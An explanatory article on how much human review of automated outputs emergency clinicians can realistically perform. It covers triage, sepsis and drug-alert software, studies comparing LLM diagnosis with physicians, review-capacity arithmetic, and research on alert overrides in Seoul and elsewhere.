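# Human review of automated decisions in emergency medicine: what oversight is feasible when staff can check only a few items

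## What is automated in an emergency department, and what counts as review

An emergency department (ED) is the part of a hospital that receives unscheduled, urgent patients. Staff decide quickly and on incomplete information, and hospitals have given them a growing number of programs that estimate how urgent a case is, warn of dangerous infections, check drug orders, mark suspicious scans, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. Most of these programs are clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Amiot and Potier, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, contrast older systems, which apply rules that experts wrote in advance, with newer ones that learn patterns from data. The newer systems include large language models (LLMs), which read and write ordinary text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

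An automated output is any score, flag, recommendation, draft or action that software produces about a patient. Laws and hospital policies call for a clinician to review these outputs, but staff have time to check only a few properly.

EDs vary widely in how much of this software they use. Glauser (2025), in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, found individual emergency physicians choosing tools according to their own tolerance for risk. Hashim Kareemi, who practises in Vancouver, thinks ChatGPT has no place in routine care but consults OpenEvidence, a tool that draws its answers from peer-reviewed research. Kerstin de Wit of Queen's University built a program that flags patients at risk of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) but could not find a hospital willing to connect it to live records. Every kind of tool in the following example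 exists, though probably no department uses that exact set.

### One patient, six outputs

Marian Doyle is an invented patient. She is 71, takes the blood thinner warfarin, and arrives by ambulance with a fever two days after falling and hitting her head.

A nurse first triages arriving patients, which means sorting them by urgency, usually on a five-level scale where level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse enters Marian's complaint and vital signs, and software proposes level 3. Amiot and Potier worry particularly about this kind of output, because an unexplained low priority can mean a long wait for a patient who should be seen sooner.

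While Marian waits, another program recalculates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, each time a new measurement reaches her record. When the score crosses a threshold, a prompt (a message telling a clinician to check something) appears on the physician's screen. The timing of the prompt matters. Glauser recounts a STAT News investigation of a sepsis algorithm that had learned to treat antibiotic use as a sign of sepsis, so it sometimes alerted staff only after a doctor had ordered the antibiotics.

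The physician suspects a urinary infection and orders an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. A drug-order check compares the order with Marian's medication list and warns of a bleeding risk. The physician also orders a head scan. Image software marks a possible bleed and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's reading list, but the radiologist finds no bleed. (A Toronto team has built a related tool that identifies brain-injury patients who urgently need a neurosurgeon.) Next, an LLM reads the chart and lists five possible diagnoses, with urinary infection first and pulmonary embolism fourth. Finally, a scribe program drafts the note from the audio of the consultation. The draft states that Marian stopped taking warfarin last year, but she still takes it.

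The patient goes home that evening with a different antibiotic. Software has produced an urgency level, a sepsis score, a drug warning, a scan flag, a list of diagnoses and a note. The scan flag and the note were both wrong. Somebody noticed the error in the scan flag, but whether anybody notices the one in the note depends on what the physician does in the next half minute.

### Advice, default action and checking

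Some of these programs only offer suggestions, such as a proposed triage level or a list of diagnoses, which have no effect until someone adopts them. The scan software reorders the reading list without anyone's approval unless a person stops it. For drug orders, the physician decides and the software checks the order.

How the hospital sets up the software determines which arrangement applies, and the hospital can switch the same program from one to another overnight. If the proposed level 3 takes effect at once and the nurse may amend it later, the program's advice has become a default action, even though the program itself has not changed.

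The best-documented recent trial of software that a human could stop comes from primary care, not an ED. It tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. Between April and November 2025, patients of a Boston clinic who had already booked an appointment chatted with AMIE in writing from home, and it took their history and offered possible diagnoses. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, a doctor watched every conversation live and could step in if the patient was at risk, was in distress or asked them to. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports no safety stops among 98 patients, one hallucination (an invented statement presented as fact) and five cases in which the supervisors had to clarify something. These results are encouraging, but the clinic had screened out emergencies beforehand, and a doctor had to follow every chat from start to finish.

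Few EDs could spare that, but the other arrangements take time too. Physicians have to read advice before they decide, and a check on an order interrupts them afterward. In Marian's case, the same physician has to deal with the sepsis prompt, the drug warning, the diagnosis list and the draft note, and also respond if the radiologist calls about the scan. Alister Martin, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Glauser that he has about three minutes with the chart of a patient arriving by ambulance before he must start making decisions. He described closing the existing pop-ups as "like a sword fight". He would like AI to summarize the chart. But a summary is also an automated output, and one that leaves out the warfarin is dangerous in much the same way as Marian's note.

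### What counts as review

Review means that a person examines an automated output and has the power to change it or its effect. Several hospital practices resemble review but lack either the examination or the power.

The physician who signs Marian's draft goes on record as responsible for it, whether or not she noticed the line about warfarin. She has reviewed the note only if she compared that line with the medication list before signing, rather than scrolling past it. The record looks the same either way, so a count of signed notes is poor evidence that anyone is checking.

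Amiot and Potier call for structured override processes in AI-based triage so that staff can step in quickly. Review needs something like this, because examining a decision is pointless if staff can't change it. But a department could install an override button on every screen and still have no review if nobody has time to consider whether to use it.

Later audit, by contrast, allows careful review but comes too late to help the patients whose cases are reviewed. A quality team that examines fifty triage levels from last month can still use what it finds to adjust a threshold for future patients. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (2025) draws a similar distinction between real-time decision support and feedback to clinicians through quality improvement.

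Under this definition, a triage nurse who settles on level 3 before looking at the screen and then sees the same number there has reviewed it, even if the check took a second, because she had examined the patient and would have changed a different number. A nurse who sees the 3 first and finds it plausible is a more doubtful case, which borders on over-reliance on the software. A sepsis prompt that arrives after the antibiotics order does not meet the requirement of power. The physician may read it closely, but the decision it was meant to prompt has already been made.

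If Marian's sepsis score had stayed low, no prompt would have appeared and nobody would have looked at the score. A low score is also an automated output, and in most departments low scores are far more common than high ones.

### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through an ED and 20 of them have sepsis. The base rate, meaning the share of all patients who have the condition, is then 2%. An invented warning tool produces these counts:

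| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 16 out of 114, or 14%. A physician who answers every prompt will see about six false alarms for each real case, even though the tool flags 80% of patients with sepsis and only 10% of those without it.

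Most of that is due to the low base rate. If 100 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same tool would flag 80 true cases and 90 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 47%. A figure from an intensive care unit, where sepsis is common, is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms an ED should expect.

The four missed patients were among the 886 the tool did not flag. Staff looking for them by hand would have to examine about 220 patients for each one they found.

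### How capable the software now is

LLMs can attempt to diagnose whatever is wrong with a patient, whereas a sepsis score covers only one condition. Two studies published in *Science* in 2026 compared LLMs with physicians on emergency department records.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, on the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians each listed diagnoses using the text of the records as it stood at triage, after the ED physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, scored each list from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

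At triage, o1 reached that standard for 51 patients (67.1%) and the two physicians for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%). All three improved as more information came in, and by admission o1 led the better physician by only two patients (81.6% against 78.9%). The blinding held up well, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The grading was less reliable, because the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a lung clot and was getting worse. The model correctly connected this to the patient's history of lupus.

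The study's methods limit what its result can support. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the sample included only patients whom the hospital admitted, so Marian, who went home, could not have been in it. The comparison physicians were internists, not emergency physicians, and the scoring counted at most five diagnoses per list. The model and the physicians worked only from text, so neither could see or hear the patient. The 2026 paper describes the task, a second opinion at fixed moments, as a proof of concept, and notes that ED decisions often depend more on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next than on the exact diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language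 model*, praised the paper but objected to a press release that referred to emergency room decisions. Brodeur cautioned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right diagnosis and also suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm.

The other study is from Microsoft, which announced it on 22 October 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several copies of a language model in different roles, such as questioning the patient, ordering tests and disputing the conclusions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system, along with a test in which a doctor or a program starts with very little information and must ask for more, while researchers track the cost. The 2026 study added 325 emergency cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical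 AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right on 80.3% of these cases and generalist physicians on 46.8%, although the physicians could consult reference materials.

The patients in these encounters were simulated from old records. Where a record held no answer to a question, the program simulating the patient could make one up, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. The researchers again used only admitted patients, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians also rechecked 71 of the cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unchecked records are wrong about as often, a score in the 80s is near the highest the answer key allows, and the software may be more accurate than its score. The records come from a database of ED stays between 2011 and 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess, compiled by Johnson, Bulgarelli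 and colleagues (*MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023). Brodeur and colleagues also drew their patients from that hospital, so although the two studies agree, their results cover only one hospital.

Microsoft's arrangement of roles seems to have made little difference on the emergency cases. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored around 85% with or without it. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* likewise attributes a large part of the system's accuracy to the underlying models. Much of the diagnostic ability therefore comes with a general-purpose model, which an ED physician can open on a phone without the hospital having bought or approved anything.

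Given written information, current software named the diagnosis more often than the physicians did in these comparisons. Neither study measured what happens to patients when clinicians act on the software's answers. Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to UA.News, consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

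### Why better software is harder to check

Greater accuracy helps patients, but it also means reviewers must check more outputs to find each error. If software gets a share *a* of its outputs right, a reviewer who picks outputs at random must examine an average of 1/(1 − *a*) to find one error. At o1's triage accuracy of 67%, that is about three lists of diagnoses. At 80% it is five, and at 99% it is a hundred. The same applies to the sepsis tool. If its sensitivity rose from 80% to 95% with false alarms unchanged, it would miss one patient in a thousand instead of four, and a reviewer would have to examine about 880 unflagged patients, on average, to find a missed case, up from 220.

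The errors that remain are also harder to notice. Amiot and Potier wrote in 2025 that LLMs do worst on rare conditions and unusual presentations, and that their invented statements are convincing and show no sign of doubt. Newer models make fewer such errors, but a reviewer can't count on the rest looking strange. The false line about warfarin in Marian's note, for example, is fluent, specific and medically ordinary.

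Review can also introduce errors when the software is more accurate than the person checking it. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time, a physician working from the same text is right 50% of the time, and, for simplicity, their errors are independent. The program would be right and the physician wrong in 40% of cases, and the reverse would be true in 10%. A physician who overruled the program at every disagreement would therefore change four correct answers to wrong ones for each error she corrected. The ratio would be worse if both tend to fail on the same difficult patients, which seems likely.

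This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer has only the information the software has, but at the bedside she often has more. A physician who asks Marian which pills she took this morning will catch the error in the note within seconds, while a colleague rereading the draft in another room would probably miss it. Brodeur and colleagues mention that clinicians routinely use cues such as a patient's audible distress, which neither the physicians nor the model had in their text-only comparison.

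## How many outputs staff have time to check

Review capacity is the number of outputs that staff can examine properly in a shift. To estimate it, divide the spare minutes in the shift by the minutes that one proper check takes:

*review capacity = spare minutes ÷ minutes per proper check*

Spare minutes are the time clinicians have left after work that cannot wait and the breaks they need. Review capacity is the number of outputs they can check in that time. Coverage is the share of outputs that somebody checks, or review capacity divided by the number of outputs. When a hospital installs another program, the number of outputs rises but review capacity stays the same, so coverage falls.

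### What a proper check involves

To check an output properly, a clinician finds the source data, works out her own answer, compares it with the output, and acts on any difference.

Marian's draft note might wrongly list her warfarin as stopped last year. To check this, the physician has to find out which drugs Marian takes now from her medication list, her pharmacy or Marian herself. The physician then corrects the note and has to tell any colleague who has already relied on it.

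Forming a view before seeing the output helps. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of American ambulance crews about AI, also reviews experiments on time pressure. People relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had little time to observe the situation first. They were less likely to follow it blindly when they had enough time to decide afterward.

How long a check takes depends on how much of this work the clinician has already done. A clinician who has not talked to Marian has to search for her medications from scratch. *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow* (Nymoen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) reports that physicians in an Oslo ED spent 7.8 minutes of each hour obtaining and documenting drug lists, and saw about one new patient an hour. They spent 3.7 of those minutes questioning patients and relatives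 and looking through records, and the rest writing. A check that repeated the search would therefore take nearly four minutes.

Even then, the source may be wrong. Nymoen and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals record an incorrect drug list for about 60% of patients on admission. If Marian's list also omits warfarin, a physician who carefully compares the note with the list won't detect the omission.

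### What the working day leaves over

Observers in Oslo followed 31 physicians for 91 hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Gathering information took 36.5% of the physicians' time, professional conversation 26.3%, documentation 24.2%, and hands-on examination and treatment 5.6%. Physicians spent about 37% of their time reading and typing at a computer, which overlapped with these categories.

Activities with no direct link to a patient took up only 6.7% of the time, or four minutes an hour. That would be 32 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and it is the study's closest measure of spare time. But it includes meals, bathroom breaks and personal calls as well as professional e-mail and online courses, so a hospital could not use all of it for checking. The department was also probably calmer than many, since its patients came by referral from primary care and Nymoen and colleagues counted only 4.0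 interruptions an hour.

Rates elsewhere tend to be higher. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies, and most of the hourly interruption rates they list fall between about 4 and 11. The highest, 11.2, comes from attending physicians in an American academic ED. In another of the studies, clinicians believed that people interrupted them individually 53.5 times a shift, while observers counted 4.26. That count is far below the others, which suggests that researchers differ over what an interruption is. A hospital that wants to know how many spare minutes its staff have should time them, because staff estimates may be far off.

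Tasks in an ED are also short. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* (Heng, 2014) cites a study in which senior physicians performed 101 separate tasks an hour. Because some overlapped, these added up to 77 minutes of activity, or about 46 seconds per task. A 90-second check therefore takes about twice as long as the average task.

Triage nurses have even less time to check outputs. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. They report that a nurse has three to five minutes to triage a patient, so a 90-second check would take 30% to 50% of that time. One nurse said that window after window popped up during entry of a patient's details, and that five or six people were waiting by the end.

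It is less certain how interruptions affect the quality of the work. In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) shadowed 36 physicians in a Sydney ED for 120 hours. Physicians were interrupted 7.9 times an hour overall and 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. They also spent 20.1% of their prescribing time multitasking, compared with 4.6% of their time overall. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records found 208 errors in the 239 drug orders that 28 of the physicians had written. Of these, 27 were clinical, such as a wrong drug or dose, and the rest were legal or procedural, such as a missing maximum dose.

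When physicians were interrupted while prescribing, their rate of clinical errors was 2.82 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49). Multitasking was associated with a procedural error rate 1.86 times as high. Physicians who had slept less than usual made clinical errors at about 16 times the normal rate, but that estimate is based on few sessions and has a wide confidence interval, from about 5 to 56.

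The Sydney study covered one department that used paper charts, and 94% of the errors were minor or insignificant. It was the only one of the 19 studies in Klanjšek and colleagues' review that measured task errors directly, and they conclude that nobody has established a causal link from distraction to patient harm. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no detectable effect on diagnosis. But checking a drug order seems closer to prescribing than to diagnosis, since checking and prescribing both require the physician to keep exact names and doses in mind, so the Sydney result is probably the better guide here.

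Interruptions reduce the number of outputs a physician can check even if they cause no errors, because a physician who breaks off a check needs time to find her place again. If interruptions arrive at random at a rate of *r* per minute, the chance of at least one during a check lasting *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At the Sydney average, this is 18% for a 90-second check and 48% for a five-minute check.

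### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A physician sees 18 patients in an eight-hour shift, and software produces 12 outputs for each patient. That is twice as many as in Marian's case, but a few more drug orders and recalculated sepsis scores would account for the difference. Checking all 216 outputs at 90 seconds each would take 5.4 hours. If the physician has 15 spare minutes, she can check 10 outputs, or 4.6%. Checking all 216 in that time would leave her about four seconds for each.

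The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Outputs | Time to check all | Checks possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 5.4 hours | 10 | 4.6% |
| 8 patients | 96 | 2.4 hours | 10 | 10.4% |
| 6 outputs per patient | 108 | 2.7 hours | 10 | 9.3% |
| 24 outputs per patient | 432 | 10.8 hours | 10 | 2.3% |
| 30 seconds per check | 216 | 1.8 hours | 30 | 13.9% |
| 5 minutes per check | 216 | 18 hours | 3 | 1.4% |
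| 30 spare minutes | 216 | 5.4 hours | 20 | 9.3% |

None of these changes alone brings coverage to 15%. If all four apply together, the physician can check every output. Eight patients with 6 outputs each make 48 outputs, which take 24 minutes to check at 30 seconds apiece, and the physician has 30 minutes. With any three of the four changes, more than a third of the outputs go unchecked. A quiet department with few programs could perhaps achieve complete review.

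Patient numbers affect coverage more than the table shows, because each extra patient also takes up spare minutes. If the rest of the eight hours goes on the 18 patients, each takes just under 26 minutes. With one patient fewer, the physician would have about 41 spare minutes, enough for 27 checks and 13% coverage. With one patient more, she would have no time for checks. A hospital that bases its review capacity on an average shift will therefore overestimate how many outputs staff can check on a busy one.

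The formula also assumes that all spare time can be used for checks. Unless the physician can stop halfway through a check and resume without loss, 15 minutes split into six gaps of two and a half minutes allows only six 90-second checks rather than ten, and 15 minutes split into one-minute gaps allows none.

If the physician checks ten outputs at random, she will find about two of the shift's 43 errors if the software gets 80% of its outputs right, and one error roughly every ten shifts if it gets 99% right. She would find more if she knew which ten to check, or if a colleague could check some of the rest.

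### What it costs to review AI work

The 90 seconds in the example is a guess, and few researchers have measured how long clinicians need to review AI output. Two studies measured something similar, though neither took place in an ED.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE chatbot that takes a patient's history by text but must not give individual medical advice. When the chat ends, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later opens the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen, makes any edits she wants, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this whenever she is free, unlike the doctors who supervised AMIE at the Boston clinic.

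In this simulation study, actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE. Twenty physicians with a median of 12 years in practice then oversaw the cases without knowing who or what had taken the history. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

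Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the physician time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This is a substantial reduction, but the comparison is between two separate studies, not randomized groups. Oversight still takes a lot of time for someone who has only spare minutes. If a full consultation took 20 minutes (an invented figure), overseeing a case would take 12, and the physician in the worked example could oversee one case per shift.

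Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the overseeing physicians, who found the editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. The physicians spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

Independent physicians who compared the versions judged that the overseers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The overseers' edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved diagnostic quality in 12. This is roughly what one would expect if g-AMIE's diagnoses were already better than the ones its overseers would have made. Vedadi and colleagues offer other explanations: the best notes had the most room to get worse by chance, the overseers had no training in the task, and the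 raters may have wanted different things in a note than the overseers did.

The overseers consistently corrected g-AMIE's invented statements. They had the transcript beside the note, so they could look up what the patient had said. They had no such source for the diagnosis, and they could not question or examine the patient.

In the other study, the physicians seem to have saved no time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had a small language model draft reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts on a page that showed charts of the patient's data beside the sentences they supported. Physicians typically take 15 minutes or more to write such a report by hand.

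The drafts averaged 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant as good as the physicians' usual handwritten reports. The physicians changed about 8% of the content, and raised one minor concern and no serious ones. But the average on the question about time and effort saved was 4.79, which is statistically indistinguishable from no saving. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. Because the physicians remained responsible for the whole report, they checked all of it, including the parts they didn't change.

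That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The physicians rated the time saved on a questionnaire, and nobody timed their work. Their average ratings also differed (4.00, 5.00 and 5.38), and 24 reports could easily be too few to detect a modest saving.

The two results are compatible if the time saved depends on what the software replaces. With g-AMIE, the physician did not have to conduct a typed interview, and reading the transcript is quicker. The report software replaced only the writing, and a physician who verifies a report must still go through the data she would have used to write it. An ED scribe program is more like the report software, because the physician has to talk to the patient anyway. It saves her only typing time, and careful checking could use up much of that. A triage level or a drug warning is far smaller than a consultation or a report, so 90 seconds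 may be about right for checking one of those but too little for a full note.

### Checking at a glance

Experienced clinicians might reply that they don't need 90 seconds because they can see at once when something is wrong. If a check took them only five seconds, they could review 180 of the 216 outputs, or 83%, in 15 minutes.

*Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* reports an experiment in which emergency physicians listened to a medical student present a patient and broke off to screen heart tracings for signs of a major heart attack. Switching between the two tasks did not measurably lower their accuracy. Experience seems to protect against serious mistakes. In the Sydney study, Westbrook and colleagues found that registrars, who were still training as specialists, made clinical prescribing errors at about 19 times the rate of consultants,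 and the most junior doctors at about 56 times. These ratios are very imprecise because they are based on only 27 clinical errors (the interval for the most junior doctors runs from 4 to 761), but the less experienced doctors clearly had higher error rates.

Seniority, however, did not protect against procedural errors, which doctors two to three years out of medical school made at about half the rate of consultants. All of these figures cover errors that physicians made in their own orders, and noticing an error in someone else's order is a different skill.

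The larger difficulty is that a glance can catch only errors that are visible on the page. Hou and colleagues summarize research on paramedics in which experts recognize situations quickly because they know many patterns, but still have to perceive the relevant cues. A heart tracing shows everything the physician needs to judge it. Nothing in Marian's note shows that one line is false, so even a physician with 30 years' experience has to look somewhere else to find the error.

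Even experienced physicians needed more than half the time of a consultation to oversee g-AMIE. They corrected invented statements of a kind that a reader has to compare with the transcript, so a faster review might have missed them, though perhaps the physicians could have gone faster and read everything only because they felt responsible.

Some outputs take longer to check than others, and the worked example should allow for that. Suppose an experienced physician can judge 4 of each patient's 12 outputs in five seconds each, while the other 8 still take 90 seconds each and a look at the source data. Checking all 72 of the quick ones takes six minutes, which leaves nine minutes for 6 full checks among the other 144. Her overall coverage rises from 4.6% to 36%, but her coverage of the outputs whose errors she cannot see without the source data is 4.2%.

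## When clinicians override or ignore prompts, and whether they are right to

Every prompt uses some of a physician's review capacity, even if she closes it in a second. Physicians go ahead with the order they had planned after most drug warnings. Researchers usually report this as an override rate, the share of prompts that clinicians don't follow. A hospital can easily compute the rate from its records, but it is hard to interpret because the records seldom show whether the clinician read the prompt or was right to override it.

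### What the records count as an override

Marian's physician may respond to the warning about warfarin in several ways that look alike in the hospital's log.

| What the physician does | Has she read the warning? | Usual log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it, decides the risk is acceptable and keeps the order | Yes | Overridden |
| Closes it without reading it | No | Overridden |
| Never opens it, because the software shows only an icon | No | Overridden or no response |
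| Keeps the order, phones a pharmacist and changes the drug 40 minutes later | Yes | Overridden |

Strictly, a clinician overrides a prompt only if she sees it and proceeds against it. The physician who reads the warning and keeps the order is the only one of the four who does this, and hers is the only decision an expert could sensibly judge right or wrong on its reasoning. The physician who closes the box unread may also be right, but only by luck or because she already knew what it contained.

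A log can't show how often each of these happens. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful. The paper does not give the share of alerts that they left unread.

Logs can also miss overrides. If a physician deletes an order when the warning appears and enters the same order again an hour later, the log records the physician as having complied.

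Some software asks clinicians why they overrode an alert, but the recorded reason is of limited use because it doesn't show whether anyone followed up. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common reasons are that the physician will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. If Marian's physician keeps the antibiotic and selects "will monitor", the log entry is the same whether or not anyone books a blood test. Booking one for Thursday would deal with much of the danger, but she might have picked that reason only because it was first on the menu, with no test booked and the danger unaddressed.

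### The Seoul emergency department

The largest detailed study of overrides in an ED is from a 2,000-bed teaching hospital in Seoul. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analyzed 18 months of drug orders by 611 physicians across 101,186 visits. The software issued 102,887 alerts, or about 14 for every 100 orders, and physicians overrode 65,616 of them (63.8%).

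These alerts appear as a line of text with the order while the physician is typing, and she can finish the order without clicking on them. Yoo and colleagues therefore inferred overrides from the orders, counting one when a physician left the dose unchanged after a dose alert or ordered both drugs after an interaction alert. Their rule matched the judgment of two clinicians reading the charts in 95% of a sample, but it could not distinguish a physician who disagreed with an alert from one who never noticed it.

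| Group | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician** | | |
| Resident (in training) | 93,022 | 64.2% |
| Fellow | 8,174 | 61.1% |
| Faculty | 1,691 | 55.9% |
| **Patient's triage level** | | |
| 1 (most urgent) | 1,597 | 57.1% |
| 2 | 8,985 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 45,759 | 62.4% |
| 4 | 41,171 | 65.7% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 5,375 | 68.6% |
| **Type of alert** | | |
| Dose | 67,212 | 65.3% |
| Patient's age | 17,949 | 61.5% |
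| Pregnancy | 8,651 | 60.1% |
| Existing disease | 4,041 | 61.3% |
| Allergy | 1,583 | 51.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 1,414 | 64.4% |
| Drug interaction | 1,399 | 66.2% |
| Patient's gender | 381 | 48.0% |
| Route (for example, oral) | 239 | 73.2% |

(The table leaves out 18 alerts about breastfeeding.)

The difference by seniority contradicts the common assumption that experienced physicians override more because they already know what the alert contains. Yoo and colleagues conclude that even experienced physicians need the software's help, but other explanations seem at least as likely. Residents had far more exposure, receiving 90% of the alerts, or about 260 each over the study, compared with 17 per faculty member. A resident may also be entering a plan that a senior colleague has already settled, and so have little power to act on the alert.

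Physicians overrode alerts less often when the patient was more urgent. Even after adjustment for the other factors in the study, the odds of an override were 18% lower at level 1 (most urgent) than at level 3, and 23% higher at level 5 (least urgent). The reason for the visit mattered more than seniority or urgency. Physicians overrode 86.4% of alerts for patients with cuts and 49.4% for patients with nausea or vomiting. Perhaps patients with cuts tend to get the same few painkillers and antibiotics, so physicians already know what those alerts say.

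In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged whether the physicians were right, which Yoo and colleagues did not do. They studied alerts from the same department between August 2019 and June 2020, picking 20 drug alerts that physicians often overrode and drawing 382 cases. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the response was right.

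Park and colleagues also traced what happened to each order over the next 48 hours. Based on the log alone, physicians had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts (52.4%) and complied with 182. But at least 155 of those 182 orders were re-entered unchanged within the 48 hours. Counting these as overrides raised the override rate to 92.9%.

| | Overrode | Complied | Response could not be judged | Total |
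|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 355 | 21 | 6 | 382 |

Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant. The panel approved of 92.4% of the physicians' responses, but it would have approved of 92.7% if they had ignored every alert. Physicians wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%).

Still, the physicians were much more likely to comply with relevant alerts, following 46% of them and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones. In the log, however, overrides appeared unrelated to relevance, since 7.0% of the alerts recorded as overridden were relevant, compared with 7.7% of the others.

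Park and colleagues' figures are uncertain. Panel members often disagreed before they discussed a case. Their initial agreement was 0.47 on relevance and 0.28 on whether the response was right, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With only 28 relevant alerts, the true share that physicians miss could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The sample also leaves out drug interactions, and choosing alerts that physicians often override probably made the software look worse than it was.

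The re-orders cast doubt on the earlier figure of 63.8%, which Yoo and colleagues describe as relatively low. If physicians re-entered orders as often in 2016 and 2017, the true rate would have been about 95%. It was probably somewhat lower, because Park and colleagues sampled the most-overridden alerts and the hospital had switched to a different drug database by then.

### Why the override rate measures neither safety nor carelessness

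The override rate mixes two quite different quantities. If a share *p* of alerts is relevant, and clinicians override a share *m* of the relevant alerts and *j* of the irrelevant ones, then

*override rate = p × m + (1 − p) × j*

The risk to patients comes from *m*, the share of true warnings that clinicians override, but *m* hardly affects the overall override rate when *p*, the share of alerts that are true warnings, is small. In Park and colleagues' sample, the override rate would have been 89.0% if the physicians had acted on all 28 relevant alerts and 96.3% if they had overridden all 28, with everything else the same. A change of database could move the rate by more than that difference of about seven percentage points.

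A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists other reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. Sometimes the software is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told physicians to verify a patient's home medications, but appeared whenever a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished her part.

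A low override rate is also not evidence of safety, because physicians can lower it by accepting bad advice, as they did with eight of the irrelevant alerts in Seoul.

### Overrides in other hospitals

Drug-interaction alerts have been studied the most. In *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues collected 34 studies from hospitals and clinics, in which prescribers overrode between 55% and 98% of these alerts. In the largest study, which covered 3.1 million alerts at ten American sites, prescribers overrode 91%. Warfarin and other blood thinners were among the most frequent triggers, so physicians often see warnings like Marian's.

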